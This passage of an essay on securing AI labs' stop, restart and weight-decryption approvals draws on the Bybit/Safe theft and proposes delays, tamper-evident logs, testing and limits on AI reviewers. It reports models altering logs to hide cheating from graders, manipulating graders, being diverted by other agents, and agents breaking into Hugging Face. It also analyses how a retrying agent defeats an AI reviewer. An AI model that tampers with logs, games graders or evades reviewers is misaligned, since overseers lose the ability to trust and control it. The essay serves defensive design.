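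More separate parts also mean more parts that can fail, and a stop order may need all of them. BlockSec recommends keeping fallbacks for the signing interface, so that one supplier's breakdown can't block an urgent signature. Safe's customers had reason to want one after the theft, while the company rebuilt its infrastructure and restored service in stages. But a fallback that nobody watches is an attractive target for intruders. Key holders should probably be able to use the fallback only to sign stop orders, so that an intruder could do no more than cause an outage.

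### Delays for actions that nobody can undo

A delay between approval and effect gives people time to discover that they signed the wrong thing. BlockSec recommends one for any change of privileges. This rule would have delayed the order at Bybit, which looked like an ordinary transfer but changed who controlled the wallet. Ordinary transfers would still have gone through without delay.

The delay has to depend on what the order does, since restarts and access to the weights can usually wait but emergency stops can't. A lab might choose something like this:

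| Order | Delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a model | None | The model may be doing harm |
| Cancel a stolen key | None, if enough stop keys remain | A thief could use the key in the meantime |
| Restart a model | Several hours | Other key holders can object |
| Let a person or an unregistered machine decrypt the weights | A day | Nobody can take the copy back |
| Change the key holders, a threshold or the approval software | A day or longer | The change affects every later order |

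Without the condition on canceling keys, an intruder could block a stop by canceling the keys needed to order it. Servers that the lab has already registered need an exception to the delay, or the model would stay down for a day after every power cut. Delaying changes to the approval software would also give attackers time to exploit a known flaw while its repair waits. The lab could let a larger group approve urgent repairs immediately, but an intruder would then try to disguise a malicious change as an urgent repair.

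A delay also helps only if someone checks the pending order through a different system. If Bybit's signers had waited a day but checked only Safe's altered website, they might still have seen the same routine transfer. The lab should therefore show each pending order, on a separate display, to the holders who didn't sign it, and let any of them pause it. Because one holder could then obstruct restarts and access to weights, the pause should expire unless others support it.

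### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An append-only log accepts new entries but not changes to old ones. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so altering an entry changes every hash that follows. Whoever runs the log could still keep two versions and show each to different people. Outside parties can prevent this by keeping copies of the latest hash and comparing them.

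Such logs help against AI agents as well as human intruders. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that the graders and monitors ultimately see. BlockSec similarly wants signing logs kept where the systems that create payments can't modify them.

But even a complete log can fail to show that approvers were deceived. Bybit's transactions were on a public blockchain, which is about as open and hard to rewrite as a log can be, and the record showed valid approvals. According to Sikder, investigators learned what had gone wrong partly from a copy of the altered code that a web browser had saved. Without such a copy, they might have had little to go on, because the code disappeared from Safe's site within minutes. A lab should record what each approver's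 screen displayed along with the signature, and automatically check that the display matches what was signed before it acts on a restart or a decryption.

Making the log public would let outsiders see how often a lab restarts stopped models or opens its weights. Attackers could also learn who approves orders and when a lab is in trouble. Publishing only the hashes at first and the entries some months later would keep most of the benefit, although a burst of new hashes could still reveal that something was happening.

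### Tests against the working system

BlockSec advises testing every quarter whether signers can be reached and running a full emergency drill at least once a year. These tests are a reasonable way to find dead batteries and unreachable signers, but a poor way to find hidden changes to the code. The malicious code was on Safe's website for about 47 hours before the theft. A quarterly test at a random time would have had about a 2% chance of falling within that period. To expose the code, the test would also have had to look like one of Bybit's own transactions, because the code left everyone else's unchanged.

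It would be better for a machine on another network to compare the lab's approval website with a known good copy every few minutes. This would catch changes to the site that leave its source code untouched. Sikder reports that Sygnia found the thieves had put their code directly into Safe's cloud storage, which suggests that a review of the source code alone might have missed it. A site that shows a false page only to selected people is harder to catch, so the comparison should include the pages that key holders receive.

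The lab needs to test its key holders as well as its machines. It could occasionally show them one order on the website and a different, harmless one on the signing device, and count how many refuse to sign. If most of them sign, the device's display is not protecting the lab against substituted orders.

OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly, and it is working toward AI agents that try to break in continuously. It argues that one check isn't enough, because people keep changing a system and may open a gap by accident. Agents can test more often than a yearly audit. But the July break-in began with a test of models' hacking abilities, so these agents are also a hazard near the approval path. An agent that tests the stop controls should use test keys that no real machine accepts.

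### AI systems in the approval chain

Labs already use AI close to their approval software. In 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to "augment" human review of routine code changes in the repositories that contain its model weights and security infrastructure, especially changes to less sensitive files. Claude also sped up the re-review of small updates to changes that people had already approved. OpenAI's AccessManager used GPT-4 to suggest permissions to employees. Binance is investing more in AI-enabled detection after the theft, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*.

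An AI reviewer can read every line of every change at any hour, and it doesn't rush approvals to finish for the day. But someone can easily hide something in a small update to an approved change, because people have stopped looking. Anthropic doesn't say that Claude can approve a change by itself, and its emphasis on less sensitive files seems right. The code that displays orders, counts signatures or edits the list of key holders is usually short, so it is practical for a lab to have two people read every change to it.

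Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "auto-review" feature in which a second model examines any action that needs elevated permissions before it happens, then either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI had not turned this on for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. When OpenAI later ran the reviewer on records of the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

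That is encouraging, but "most" may not be enough against agents as persistent as OpenAI's were. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of dangerous requests, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that retries after every refusal has an 88% chance of getting at least one of 20 requests through. If the first flag suspends the agent until a person investigates, the chance falls to 10%, because the agent has to succeed on its first attempt. The 10% miss rate is hypothetical, but suspending the agent would be much safer than only refusing its requests at any similar rate.

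An AI reviewer may also overlook the same things as the model it reviews if the same company trained both on similar data. The reviewer also has to read text that the requesting model wrote. OpenAI found that messages from other agents had led its models away from their assigned goals, and that models had tried to manipulate the automated graders of their work. An agent seeking approval could try to manipulate an AI reviewer in the same way. Using a reviewer from another company would help with shared blind spots, but the lab would have to show that company's model some of its most sensitive code.

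If an AI system operates the approval software and summarizes a long request, a key holder who relies on the summary would be approving it while the key signed the request itself, much as Bybit's signers approved one thing and signed another. The summary could be wrong through an ordinary error, even without an intruder. A simple fixed program should produce the text on the signing device. An AI system can then compare the request with that text and raise an alarm if they don't match.

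A lab could therefore let AI systems object but not approve. An AI reviewer might hold a restart or a decryption until a person has examined it, or start an emergency stop, as OpenAI plans for evaluations. It would never count toward the signatures required for a restart. This division becomes harder to keep as AI systems take over more of the work around an approval, such as gathering the evidence and drafting the order, because more of what the signers know will come from AI systems.

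The path for stop orders should work with every AI component switched off, and the lab should test it that way. If the approval software depends on a model to route requests or check orders, the lab may be unable to stop that model without relying on it, and stopping it may disable the software needed for the next order.
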